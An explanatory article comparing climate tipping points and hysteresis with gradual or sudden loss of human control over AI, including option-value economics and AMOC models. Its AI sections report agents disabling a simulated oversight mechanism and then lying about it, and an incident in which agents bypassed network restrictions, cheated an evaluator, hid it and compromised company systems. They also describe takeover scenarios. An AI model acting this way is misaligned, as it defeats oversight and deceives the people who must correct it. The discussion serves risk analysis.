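# Climate tipping points and loss of control over AI: are they irreversible in the same way?

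## What are climate tipping points and loss of control over AI, and why compare them?

A climate tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, shifts into a different state and may not shift back when the warming stops. Loss of control over AI means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Climate scientists have studied tipping points for decades, using measurements, models and records of past climates. Loss of control in this sense has not happened, and researchers disagree about whether it ever could. Some of them nonetheless compare the two because, in both cases, a long series of modest, useful steps might lead to a state that nobody can reverse.

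### Forcing, feedback and tipping points

A forcing is an outside pressure on the climate. The forcing behind present warming is the slow buildup of greenhouse gases in the air, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. How far it moves the climate depends on feedbacks, which are effects of a change that act back on that change. A damping feedback weakens the change. For example, a warmer planet radiates more heat into space, which limits the warming. An amplifying feedback strengthens the change.

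The Greenland ice sheet has an amplifying feedback. The surface at its centre is about three kilometres above sea level, where the air is far colder than at the coast. As the climate warms, the ice melts faster and the surface sinks into warmer air. The warmer air melts the ice faster still and lowers the surface further, even if the climate has stopped warming.

With a little warming, this loop dies out. The ice sheet loses some height until snowfall balances melting, then settles at a somewhat smaller size. With more warming, each metre of lost height causes enough extra melting to remove more than another metre, and the ice sheet keeps shrinking even without further warming. The tipping point lies between these two cases. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly.

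The word "often" matters in that definition because tipping is not always abrupt or irreversible. A large ice sheet takes centuries or millennia to disappear, which is abrupt only by geological standards, and some systems that tip can tip back. Tipping points are not necessarily harmful either. Lenton (2025), in *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, compares a tipping point to leaning back on a chair until a small nudge sets off a fall that is "self-propelling and hard to reverse". He applies the idea to the spread of electric cars and solar power as well as to melting ice.

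Another often-discussed example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the large system of currents that carries heat north in the Atlantic. According to Global Tipping Points (2025), an assessment by 160 authors from 23 countries, the AMOC is at risk of collapse below 2 °C of global warming, and a collapse would bring severe winters to northwest Europe. The assessment reports with more confidence that warm-water coral reefs are already at their threshold, at 1.4 °C of warming. It adds that parts of the polar ice sheets "may also have crossed tipping points", which would eventually raise sea levels by several metres.

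### Delegation and loss of control

Delegation here means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people used to handle. It now goes well beyond drafting text, because AI agents can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, cites a report that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. According to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests. The agenda warns that human operators may struggle to verify this supervision.

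The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase "loss of control" for cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and people have "no clear path to regaining control". Delegating a task to AI is not enough, since a hospital that lets software draw up its staff rota can usually go back to having a manager do it. A criminal stealing and running a model does not count either, because somebody still controls it, nor does a malfunction that engineers can end by switching a machine off. The report's chapter on the subject has stricter wording, under which regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible.

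The same chapter says loss of control would require three things. AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy the systems where they had the opportunity to do so. In February 2026, on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. Agents at that time lost track of their progress on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which a system would need in order to copy itself and keep running.

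In one laboratory experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. The length of tasks that AI agents could complete had also doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a judgement based partly on their failure at long tasks would soon be out of date. Experts disagreed widely about the risk. Some thought human extinction was a plausible outcome, while others held that AI would never acquire the capabilities needed for loss of control or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

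### What assessments later in 2026 found

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report that put the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people grant them greater agency, and that current oversight mechanisms cannot adequately manage this risk. It reached no conclusion on whether existing systems could already cause an irreversible loss of control.

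In the Singapore Consensus, also from July, Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as still insufficient, though they say the evidence for every relevant capability is growing. They cite the International AI Safety Report for "insufficient", so they are repeating its earlier judgement without testing it again.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, between May and July 2026. AI agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

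Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three things have now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers or users intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel warned that stopping this incident does not assure that people can keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing.

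The panel defines loss of control more loosely than the International AI Safety Report does. The panel's definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they later regain control. The agents at OpenAI were arguably out of control for a while under this definition, but not under the report's stricter one, because people stopped them. Comparing AI with a melting ice sheet requires the stricter definition, since the likeness depends on the change being hard to reverse.

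Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's account of the incident treats a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model, and so turns corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery. The panel concedes part of this, since the immediate lesson it draws from the incident is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. The objection is also useful for thinking about delegation, because it directs attention to the people who decide what an AI system may do and who could decide otherwise.

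The later assessments do not withdraw the February judgement, but they do not independently confirm it either. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. The main new evidence is the incident itself, in which behaviour that researchers had mostly seen in laboratories occurred in the systems of two companies.

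### Sudden takeover and gradual loss

Most of the evidence so far concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. In the extreme version, a sudden takeover, a highly capable system evades its monitors, spreads to other computers and defeats attempts to shut it down. In a footnote, they distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which the broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions or other important social functions.

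The footnote changes what the February judgement covers. An AI system would need deception, long-range planning and self-copying to seize control, but not if people handed control to it. A government could in principle come to depend on AI systems that do exactly what their makers intended, and find after some years that it no longer had the staff or the knowledge to manage without them. Evidence that current systems are too weak for a takeover therefore gives little reason to think this outcome more or less likely.

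The Singapore Consensus covers both routes in one definition, which includes gradual, systemic changes in which AI systems gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. The distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control does not exactly match the one between active and passive, because a hostile system could also work slowly. The comparison with climate concerns the gradual case, in which people lose influence through many separate decisions to delegate to AI systems, without a coordinated takeover.

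### Why people compare the two

People burn coal for heat, electricity and steel, and any one power station warms the planet too little to notice. The harm is an unintended result of total emissions, and if these pass a threshold, an ice sheet such as Greenland's may keep shrinking after emissions have stopped. Delegation to AI could follow the same course. Each step saves time or money or gives a better result, and no single step looks like the one at which to stop. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has explicitly compared the accumulation of AI harms to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

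Using a tool can weaken the skill people would need if they gave the tool up. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes a clinical study of doctors who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months. When they then worked without the AI, their ability to detect tumours was about 6% lower than before. Doctors can presumably retrain, and one study of one skill cannot show that a whole society would lose the ability to manage without AI.

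In both fields, evidence may also arrive too late to act on. Global Tipping Points warns that if governments wait for certainty that a tipping point has passed, "it will be too late". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which the moment for a decision may have gone by the time the evidence exists. If both warnings are right, waiting to see is risky in both fields.

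The two stories are similar, but they may still have quite different mechanisms. An ice sheet's surface sinks through physical processes, and scientists can calculate how much extra melting a given loss of height will cause. Delegation to AI depends on the choices of companies, governments and individuals, who can change their minds. So one question is whether the two kinds of irreversibility have the same structure. Does delegation contain an amplifying feedback strong enough to keep it going once people want it to stop, and is there a threshold beyond which going back takes much more than undoing the last step?

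The other question is whether climate policy is a good precedent for limits on AI. People who propose such limits sometimes look to it as one. Governments have spent decades setting limits on warming, and in 2015 they agreed in Paris to aim for 1.5 °C and to stay well below 2 °C. These figures are negotiated benchmarks and need not match the physical thresholds of ice sheets and ocean currents. AI developers have begun to set their own limits. The UN panel notes that leading companies restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, which the companies define themselves and no outside body verifies. How useful the climate precedent is depends on how well climate governance dealt with thresholds that nobody could locate exactly, and on whether limits on AI would run into the same difficulties.

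## What does it mean to call a change irreversible, and why does it matter for decisions?

Someone who calls a change irreversible may mean that nothing could ever undo it, that undoing it would take too long or cost too much, or that nobody will choose to undo it. These claims need different evidence, and an argument that switches from one to another can make a change look more final than it is.

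### Four senses of the word

Some changes are impossible to reverse. Once a species is extinct, cutting emissions cannot bring it back. Few changes in the physical climate are permanent in this way, since ice can form again and carbon dioxide slowly leaves the air.

When climate scientists call a change irreversible, they usually mean that recovery would take too long. The IPCC's *Annex I* (2023), the glossary to its latest synthesis report, defines a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Whether a change counts as irreversible therefore depends on how far ahead someone is looking. If a forest needs 150 years to grow back, its loss is irreversible for a village planning the next 30 years, but not for a study of the next thousand years.

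The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes the IPCC's old wording, which compared recovery time with the time the change itself had taken. The old and new wordings can give opposite answers. Suppose an ice sheet melts over 3,000 years and would need another 3,000 to regrow. Its loss counts as reversible under the old wording, although no government plans that far ahead, and as irreversible under the new one. If pollution kills a lake's fish in a week and they return within a year, the loss is irreversible under the old wording but, for most purposes, reversible under the new one.

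Both wordings consider only natural recovery, which is reasonable for an ice sheet because people have no practical way to rebuild one. They fit AI badly, because no natural process returns a decision from software to a manager. If people ever lost control over AI, they could regain it only by their own efforts.

When recovery takes effort, its cost affects whether a change counts as irreversible. A city that has let developers build over an old railway line could reopen the line by buying and demolishing the houses, but that would cost far more than closing the line ever saved. The International AI Safety Report's stricter wording, "extremely costly or impossible", covers this sense as well as the first.

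A change can also last because nobody chooses to reverse it, even if they could. The IPCC uses the term lock-in for when past developments determine or constrain the future of a system, including its infrastructure, institutions and habits of behaviour. Lock-in can end, however. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right, twelve years after voters had rejected the idea in a referendum.

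### Thresholds and irreversibility are separate properties

Gavin (2006) distinguishes tipping points from points of no return in *Runaway tipping points of no return*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. Journalists have often treated the two as the same. If a change has a threshold, a small extra push at the threshold has a disproportionate effect. If a change is irreversible, removing the push does not restore the old state, at least not in time. A change can have either property without the other. Water, for example, freezes at a sharp threshold and melts again at the same temperature.

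Carbon dioxide shows the opposite combination, a lasting change without a threshold. Each tonne adds about as much warming as the one before, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Gavin judged it very unlikely, under any scenario, that levels would return to pre-industrial values within a few hundred years, and concluded that in this minimal sense the climate was already past a point of no return. Aerosols, the fine particles that come out of many of the same chimneys, clear within weeks of a cut in emissions. The difference is due to how long each substance stays in the air, not to tipping.

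Extinction is permanent, and it can happen with or without a threshold. Winters cross a threshold when they become just mild enough for an insect pest to survive them, and the pest may then wipe out a species of tree. There is no such threshold when a reservoir slowly fills the only valley where a plant grows, because each extra metre of water drowns about as many plants as the last until none remain.

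Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrinks roughly in step with warming and can return. In 2006 Gavin still listed it among the systems that might have a threshold, but estimated that even a complete summer collapse could reverse after about a decade in a cooling world. By that estimate, even if a threshold existed, crossing it would not have made the loss permanent.

The Greenland ice sheet combines a threshold with irreversibility. Snow falls there largely because the ice sheet is high, and if the ice disappeared, it would probably not grow back even in today's climate. Climate scientists call this hysteresis, which means that undoing a change requires reversing the forcing by more than the amount that caused it. Because the loss would be slow, people might have generations to move away from the coast but still have no way to stop the sea from rising.

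Researchers disagree about whether loss of control over AI has a threshold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) describes an "accumulative" version, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point and people lose control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, unlike earlier safety literature, in which a system either remains under human control or does not. Whether there is a threshold does not determine whether the loss is permanent. A company could lose control of a system at a definite moment and regain it the next day, while a country could lose influence too gradually to notice and never recover it.

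### The point of no return

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent an outcome, and it may come long before the outcome itself. Suppose warming will push an ice sheet past its threshold in 2070, and replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and furnaces takes 30 years. The last chance to start is then 2040, although nothing special happens to the ice that year.

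In 2006 the climate scientist James Hansen said that about ten years remained for serious action to prevent dangerous climate change. He was giving a deadline for action, not predicting that an ice sheet would collapse by 2016. Gavin interprets this as a point of no return for people and the climate together, because decisions about power stations and other infrastructure lock in emissions for decades.

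Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the point of no return for AI as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI system holds political power, and the post illustrates this with three imagined cases.

In one case, developers have built a superhuman AI agent and kept it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it with what people want. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another case, many weak, specialised systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third case, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal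 that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

Only the isolated agent is more capable than people in general. In the other cases the machines are fairly weak, and people have lost the ability to act together. The specialised systems case is closest to gradual disempowerment, because it can happen without anyone losing a fight with an AI system.

Kokotajlo supports the argument with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about catastrophes in general. Ord gives the example of climate change, whose effects come so late that people could pass the point of no return well before feeling them. He recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" instead of on the event. Kokotajlo adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

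One critic of the post objected that a point of no return exists only in relation to people's means of intervening. A strong net can catch a falling ball later than a weak net can, so there is no single moment after which nothing can stop the ball. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had tied the idea to a particular group and its current influence. The objection also applies to ice. If people could cheaply remove carbon dioxide from the air, the 2040 deadline in the example above would be later. A claim that some date is the point of no return is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who could act and by what means.

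Some writers on AI risk also distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the hard point, AI systems can stop people from switching them off. At the soft point, people could still switch them off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on them. These writers expect the soft point to come first and to be about as difficult to recover from. The IPCC makes a similar distinction for adaptation to climate change. At a hard limit, no adaptive action can avoid intolerable risks, while at a soft limit, options for avoiding them may exist but are not currently available.

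OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users because many people liked it. This is a small example of attachment to an AI system leading a company to reverse a shutdown it was technically able to carry out. But it was a commercial decision about one product, so it is weak evidence of whether a government could shut down a system that its tax office or army relied on.

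A lack of political will at one moment is not enough to create a soft point of no return, because the will can come back. A government that refuses to act this year might act after an election or a wave of unemployment. Defenders of the idea answer that institutions could become so captured that nobody with an independent will to govern remains. Anyone who claims that a soft point exists must therefore name a mechanism that keeps the will from coming back. Dependence might be such a mechanism, if the officials who would have to decide on a shutdown got their information, revenue and advice from the systems they would be shutting down.

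### How researchers grade loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control on two scales. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt harm already under way. The team read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 detailed enough to estimate the economic damage.

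They then divided the outcomes into three classes. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. The upper limit for this class is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this class. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the other four scenarios, which all end in human extinction, are in this class.

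Persistence in this scheme differs from irreversibility in the IPCC's sense. Stix and colleagues compare ending an event to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. An event that engineers end within an hour would score low on persistence even if the damage took decades to repair.

The chart of the 12 scenarios also cannot show whether severe losses of control tend to last. The team used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, reasoning that longer incidents generally cost more, so each scenario's two scores are identical. They also left out human disempowerment because its nature is too uncertain, which removes the case most similar to slow warming. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when people lost control.

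Official definitions disagree about whether loss of control must be permanent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk that people become unable to reliably steer, change or switch off a model, and does not say how long the loss must last. Read literally, this definition would cover the wiped database, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended it to, because the code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole EU market. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date".

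A loss of control can meet the International AI Safety Report's condition of "no clear path to regaining control" and still be reversible, because a path can exist before anyone sees it. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues examined, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal. People have no clear way to regain control at first, but they eventually take the systems offline and slowly recover.

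### Option value

Irreversibility matters for decisions because people may later learn something that would change their choice, and they can't act on it if the choice is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this an economic argument about developing natural land. Claude Henry published a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect, in the same year.

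A made-up example with two periods shows how the argument works. A town is deciding whether to drain a wetland for farming. Farmland would bring in 10 million euros in each period. The wetland is worth 8 million in the first period. In the second, it will be worth 18 million if it turns out to protect the town from floods and nothing if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the town waits, it can still drain the wetland at the start of the second period.

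Draining the wetland at once brings in 10 in each period, or 20 in total. Suppose first that no new evidence will arrive. A wetland left in place is worth 9 on average in the second period, less than the 10 from farmland, so the town would drain it then anyway. Waiting therefore brings in 8 in the first period and 10 in the second, or 18 in total, so draining at once is better.

Now suppose that a flood study will show before the second period whether the wetland is valuable. If it is, the town keeps it and gets 18. Otherwise the town drains it and gets 10. The average is 14, so waiting is worth 8 + 14 = 22, which is more than the town would get by draining at once. If the town could restore a drained wetland instantly and for free, it would do even better to drain first and decide later, because it would get 10 + 14 = 24.

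| Situation | Drain now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Draining is permanent, no study | 20 | 18 |
| Draining is permanent, study arrives in time | 20 | 22 |
| Restoration is free, study arrives in time | 24 | 22 |

The case for waiting depends on both irreversibility and the prospect of learning. It does not depend on the town disliking risk, because the town is only comparing averages. The study adds 4 million to the value of waiting, and economists call this extra value option value or, more exactly, quasi-option value. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) quotes a definition that compares the best decision with the decision of someone who ignores the chance to learn. By that measure, the town gains 2 million, the difference between 22 and 20.

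In this example, the cost of restoration is prohibitive at 8 million or more, because it would use up the whole gain from restoring the wetland. The town would not restore it even after learning that it should have kept it, which for this decision is the same as being unable to. But waiting is already better than draining now if restoration costs more than 4 million, and the two are equally good at exactly 4 million. A change can therefore deserve extra caution even if it is physically possible to reverse.

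The timing of the evidence matters just as much. If the study might not arrive before the second period, waiting is worth less than 22, and its advantage disappears once the chance of the study arriving in time falls to one half. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker in what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", where evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and policymakers may have to choose without it. A town that expects no useful evidence in time has to decide using the odds it has now.

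### Precaution can be irreversible too

In climate debates, "wait and see" usually means continuing to emit. Unlike waiting in the wetland example, this means taking the step that people cannot easily reverse. But cutting emissions also involves commitments. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that most investment spending is a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover, and that firms can delay it while they wait for information. A wind farm or a rebuilt steelworks fits this description. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models a permanent cut in emissions as a single irreversible decision with a sunk cost.

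Sunk costs can reverse the town's choice. Suppose that keeping the wetland in the first period requires pumps that cost 3 million. If the town can never resell them, waiting is worth 19 million instead of 22 million, and draining at once is better. Now suppose the town can resell the pumps at full price if it later drains the wetland, which happens half the time. Their average cost falls to 1.5 million, so waiting is worth 20.5 million and is again the better choice. Whether the town can undo the precaution therefore matters in the same way as whether it can undo the damage.

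*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that delaying emissions cuts can be the best policy if scientists learn quickly and the climate responds slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping favour early action. It also reports that, with realistic figures for the climate, the irreversibility of emissions usually outweighs the value of waiting to learn more, which supports taxing carbon soon.

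Irreversibility is a good reason to look for option value, but it does not prove that caution is the better choice. Arrow and Fisher's result applies most directly to all-or-nothing choices like the town's. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees more caution for every kind of information that might arrive.

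The numbers are much harder to estimate for delegation to AI. Researchers disagree widely about the chance of a lasting loss of control, and nobody can say when decisive evidence will arrive. Delay also causes permanent harm. If a hospital waits a year to adopt an AI tool for finding tumours, adopting it then won't help the patients whose tumours it could have found in time this year.

Some evidence about AI also comes only from using it, whereas the town learns about its wetland by leaving it alone. A company that never lets an agent handle real orders won't find out how it fails with them. This makes waiting less useful and trials that people can end more useful. The hospital can learn from the tool and still be able to give it up, as long as enough of its doctors keep setting aside time to read scans without it.

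## How can slow warming cause a change that later cooling does not undo?

A single equation is enough to produce hysteresis:

dx/dt = x − x³ + F

Here x is the state of a system, F is the forcing, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The first term, x, is an amplifying feedback because it pushes the state away from zero, and the push grows as the state moves further away. The second term, −x³, is a damping feedback that is weak near zero but outweighs the first term when x is above 1 or below −1. The quantities have no units and do not represent any particular part of the climate.

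### Two stable states and a jump between them

When F is zero, the two feedbacks cancel at x = −1, 0 and 1, so a system at any of these values stays there. A nudge from −1 to −0.9 makes dx/dt about −0.17, so x moves back towards −1. The same happens around 1. Around 0, even the smallest nudge grows until x reaches −1 or 1. The system is therefore bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same forcing. The unstable state at 0 is the border between them.

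x starts at −1, and F rises slowly enough for x to settle after each step. The table gives the states at which x can rest.

| Forcing F | Lower stable state | Unstable border | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| about 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

At first, x rises slowly from −1, and it would return to −1 if F went back to zero. Meanwhile, the border moves down towards the lower state. When F reaches about 0.385, the lower state and the border meet at −0.58 and vanish, which mathematicians call a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. Only the upper state is left, and x jumps to about 1.15.

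Returning F to zero does not reverse the jump. The lower state exists again, but x stays above the border at 0 and settles at 1. The upper state vanishes only when F falls below about −0.385, and x then drops from 0.58 to −1.15. The forcing must therefore fall by 0.77 to undo a change caused by a rise of 0.385. When F is zero, the system can be in either state, depending on the earlier values of F.

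### The salt feedback in the Atlantic

Stommel (1961), in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow*, found the same behaviour in a thought experiment with two stirred vessels of water, one warm and salty, the other cold and fresh. Heat and salt enter through the vessels' porous walls, heat faster than salt. An overflow connects the vessels at the top, and a thin tube connects them at the bottom. Water flows through the tube from the vessel with denser water to the other.

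Cold and salt both make water denser. The temperature contrast drives water through the tube from the cold vessel to the warm one, and the salt contrast drives it the other way because the warm vessel is saltier. When the flow is fast, water leaves each vessel before much of a salt contrast can build up, so the temperature contrast remains stronger and keeps the flow fast. When the flow is slow, the salt contrast grows and can reverse the flow.

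For one choice of values, Stommel found three possible flows, with strengths of −1.1, −0.30 and +0.23, where the sign gives the direction. The fast temperature-driven flow (−1.1) and the weak reverse flow (+0.23) are stable, but the slightest disturbance would end the middle one. Stommel also pointed out that a small change in one parameter, which depends on the tube's resistance, could make the fast flow jump to the reverse one. Restoring the parameter would not bring the fast flow back.

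In the Atlantic, the AMOC carries salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. If rain or meltwater dilutes the water there, it sinks less readily. The circulation then weakens and brings less salt, which makes the northern water even fresher. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback. After a collapse, so little salt arrives that the northern water can stay too light to sink even after the extra fresh water stops.

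The oceanographer Paola Cessi later reduced Stommel's model to one equation by assuming that the temperature contrast stays constant. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, use it in this form:

dy/dt = F − y[1 + 6.2(1 − y)²]

Here y is the scaled difference in salinity between the tropics and the North Atlantic, and F is the fresh water added to the North Atlantic. When multiplied out, the right-hand side contains y³, just as the first equation contains x³, and this equation has the same two folds. The strong circulation disappears when F rises above about 1.30, and the flow drops from about 6 to about 2 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second). It recovers only when F falls below about 0.96. In this case, F has to fall by about a quarter from the level that caused the collapse to restore the old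 state, but it need not change sign.

### Tipping below the threshold

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this slow passage through a fold from two other routes to tipping. One is noise-induced tipping, in which random fluctuations push a system across the border while the forcing is still below the threshold. In the first equation, a disturbance has to move x by 1 to reach the border when F is 0, but only by 0.45 when F is 0.3. If we picture the state as a ball in a valley, the ridge that keeps it there is a tenth as high at F = 0.3 as at F = 0.

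A few unusual years in a row might therefore tip a system that would have recovered from the same weather a century earlier. The system then stays in its new state, although the forcing has not changed. With noise, the threshold is no longer sharp. Tipping becomes more likely the closer F gets to 0.385 and the longer it stays near that value.

The other route is rate-induced tipping, which depends on how fast the forcing changes. The first equation cannot tip this way if F rises from zero to a level below 0.385. Because x starts at −1, which is below the border at every such level, it settles in the lower state however quickly F rises.

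Rate-induced tipping requires a stable state that moves faster than the system can follow. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes a linear model with a "tipping radius" that Ashwin and colleagues used to illustrate this. Suppose a system follows a moving target and closes the gap at a rate of a tenth per year. If the target moves 1 unit a year, the gap grows towards 10 units. If it moves 2 units a year, the gap grows towards 20. If the target attracts the system only within 15 units, the system can follow the slow target indefinitely but loses the fast one after about 14 years. Even if both targets stop at the same place and the stable state still exists there, the system that was following the fast target does not reach it.

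### The Utrecht study on the pace of warming

In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) found this kind of tipping in a comprehensive climate model. Their three simulations differed only in how fast carbon dioxide rose from its pre-industrial level of about 285 parts per million (ppm) to roughly four times that level. Atmospheric carbon dioxide actually rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025.

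| Rise in CO₂ per year | Length of simulation | What happened to the AMOC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | Still stable at 5.5 °C of warming |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapse began at 2.02 °C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | Collapse began at 1.99 °C |

In the slow simulation, surface and deep water in the North Atlantic became lighter at the same pace, so surface water could still sink. Warming also increased evaporation, which left the Atlantic saltier. Sea ice retreated, which reduced the supply of meltwater and exposed more of the sea to cold air. After about 770 years, deep mixing began in the Labrador Sea, which ice had covered, and the circulation strengthened by about 3 sverdrups.

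These stabilising changes take centuries. In the two faster simulations, the surface water became lighter before the deep water could adjust, and dense water stopped forming at the surface. Heat started the collapse, and the salt-advection feedback then completed it. Dense water formation fell close to zero about a century before the flow dropped below 5 sverdrups, so a collapse could be well under way while the current still looked fairly strong.

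The warming levels in the table depend on how van Westen and colleagues set up the model. Without adjustment, its AMOC is too stable, which they attribute to known errors in how climate models simulate salinity. To correct for this, they added 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to the North Atlantic throughout all three simulations. The model's AMOC collapses at about 0.5 sverdrups even without warming, so all three simulations began close to that threshold. In a separate comparison under an intermediate emissions scenario, the AMOC collapsed when they added 0.45 sverdrups but recovered when they added 0.18. The contrast between slow and fast warming is therefore more informative than the 2 °C figure.

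The contrast comes mainly from one model, as a referee notes in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), though van Westen and colleagues compare parts of it with other models. Simulations elsewhere have also produced a rate-dependent collapse, but only from about seven times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. However, van Westen and colleagues report that most of the newer models they checked show the same stabilising change they found, in which the deep Atlantic becomes saltier when the circulation survives, although the signal is small.

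The team also estimated a critical pace for the real ocean. Other models suggest that a collapse might begin at about 2.5 °C of warming, which the world could reach around 2060. Reaching that level from today's 1.5 °C would require warming of 0.29 °C per decade, which is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36 °C. The estimate is rough, and the critical pace would depend on the ocean's initial state.

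It is less clear whether such a collapse would last. In related simulations, van Westen and colleagues held greenhouse gases constant from 2100 to 2500, and the collapsed AMOC stayed weak. They do not rule out a later recovery, so they avoid the term "tipping point" for collapses caused by warming. If the strong circulation remains a possible state in a warmer climate, a collapse could be reversible in principle and still last for centuries. For anyone planning only decades ahead, such a collapse would be irreversible in the IPCC's sense.

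### Why a threshold can be passed briefly

Tipping takes time even after the forcing crosses a fold. Suppose F in the first equation rises to 0.395, just above the threshold. When x is near −0.58, the feedbacks and the forcing almost cancel, so x rises at a speed of only 0.01. By the time x reaches 0, its speed is about 0.4. The system therefore spends most of the transition near where its old state was, and if F falls soon enough, x goes back down.

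How soon F must fall to prevent the shift to the upper state depends on how far it falls. If F drops to zero at once, x returns to −1 if it is still below 0. If F drops only to 0.3, the border between returning and shifting is at x = −0.34, so a system that has reached −0.2 continues to the upper state. The point of no return therefore comes later if people can reduce the forcing further or faster.

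Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, turned this into a formula. They considered a forcing that rises slowly past a fold, peaks and falls again. The system avoids tipping if, approximately,

d × R × t² ≤ 16

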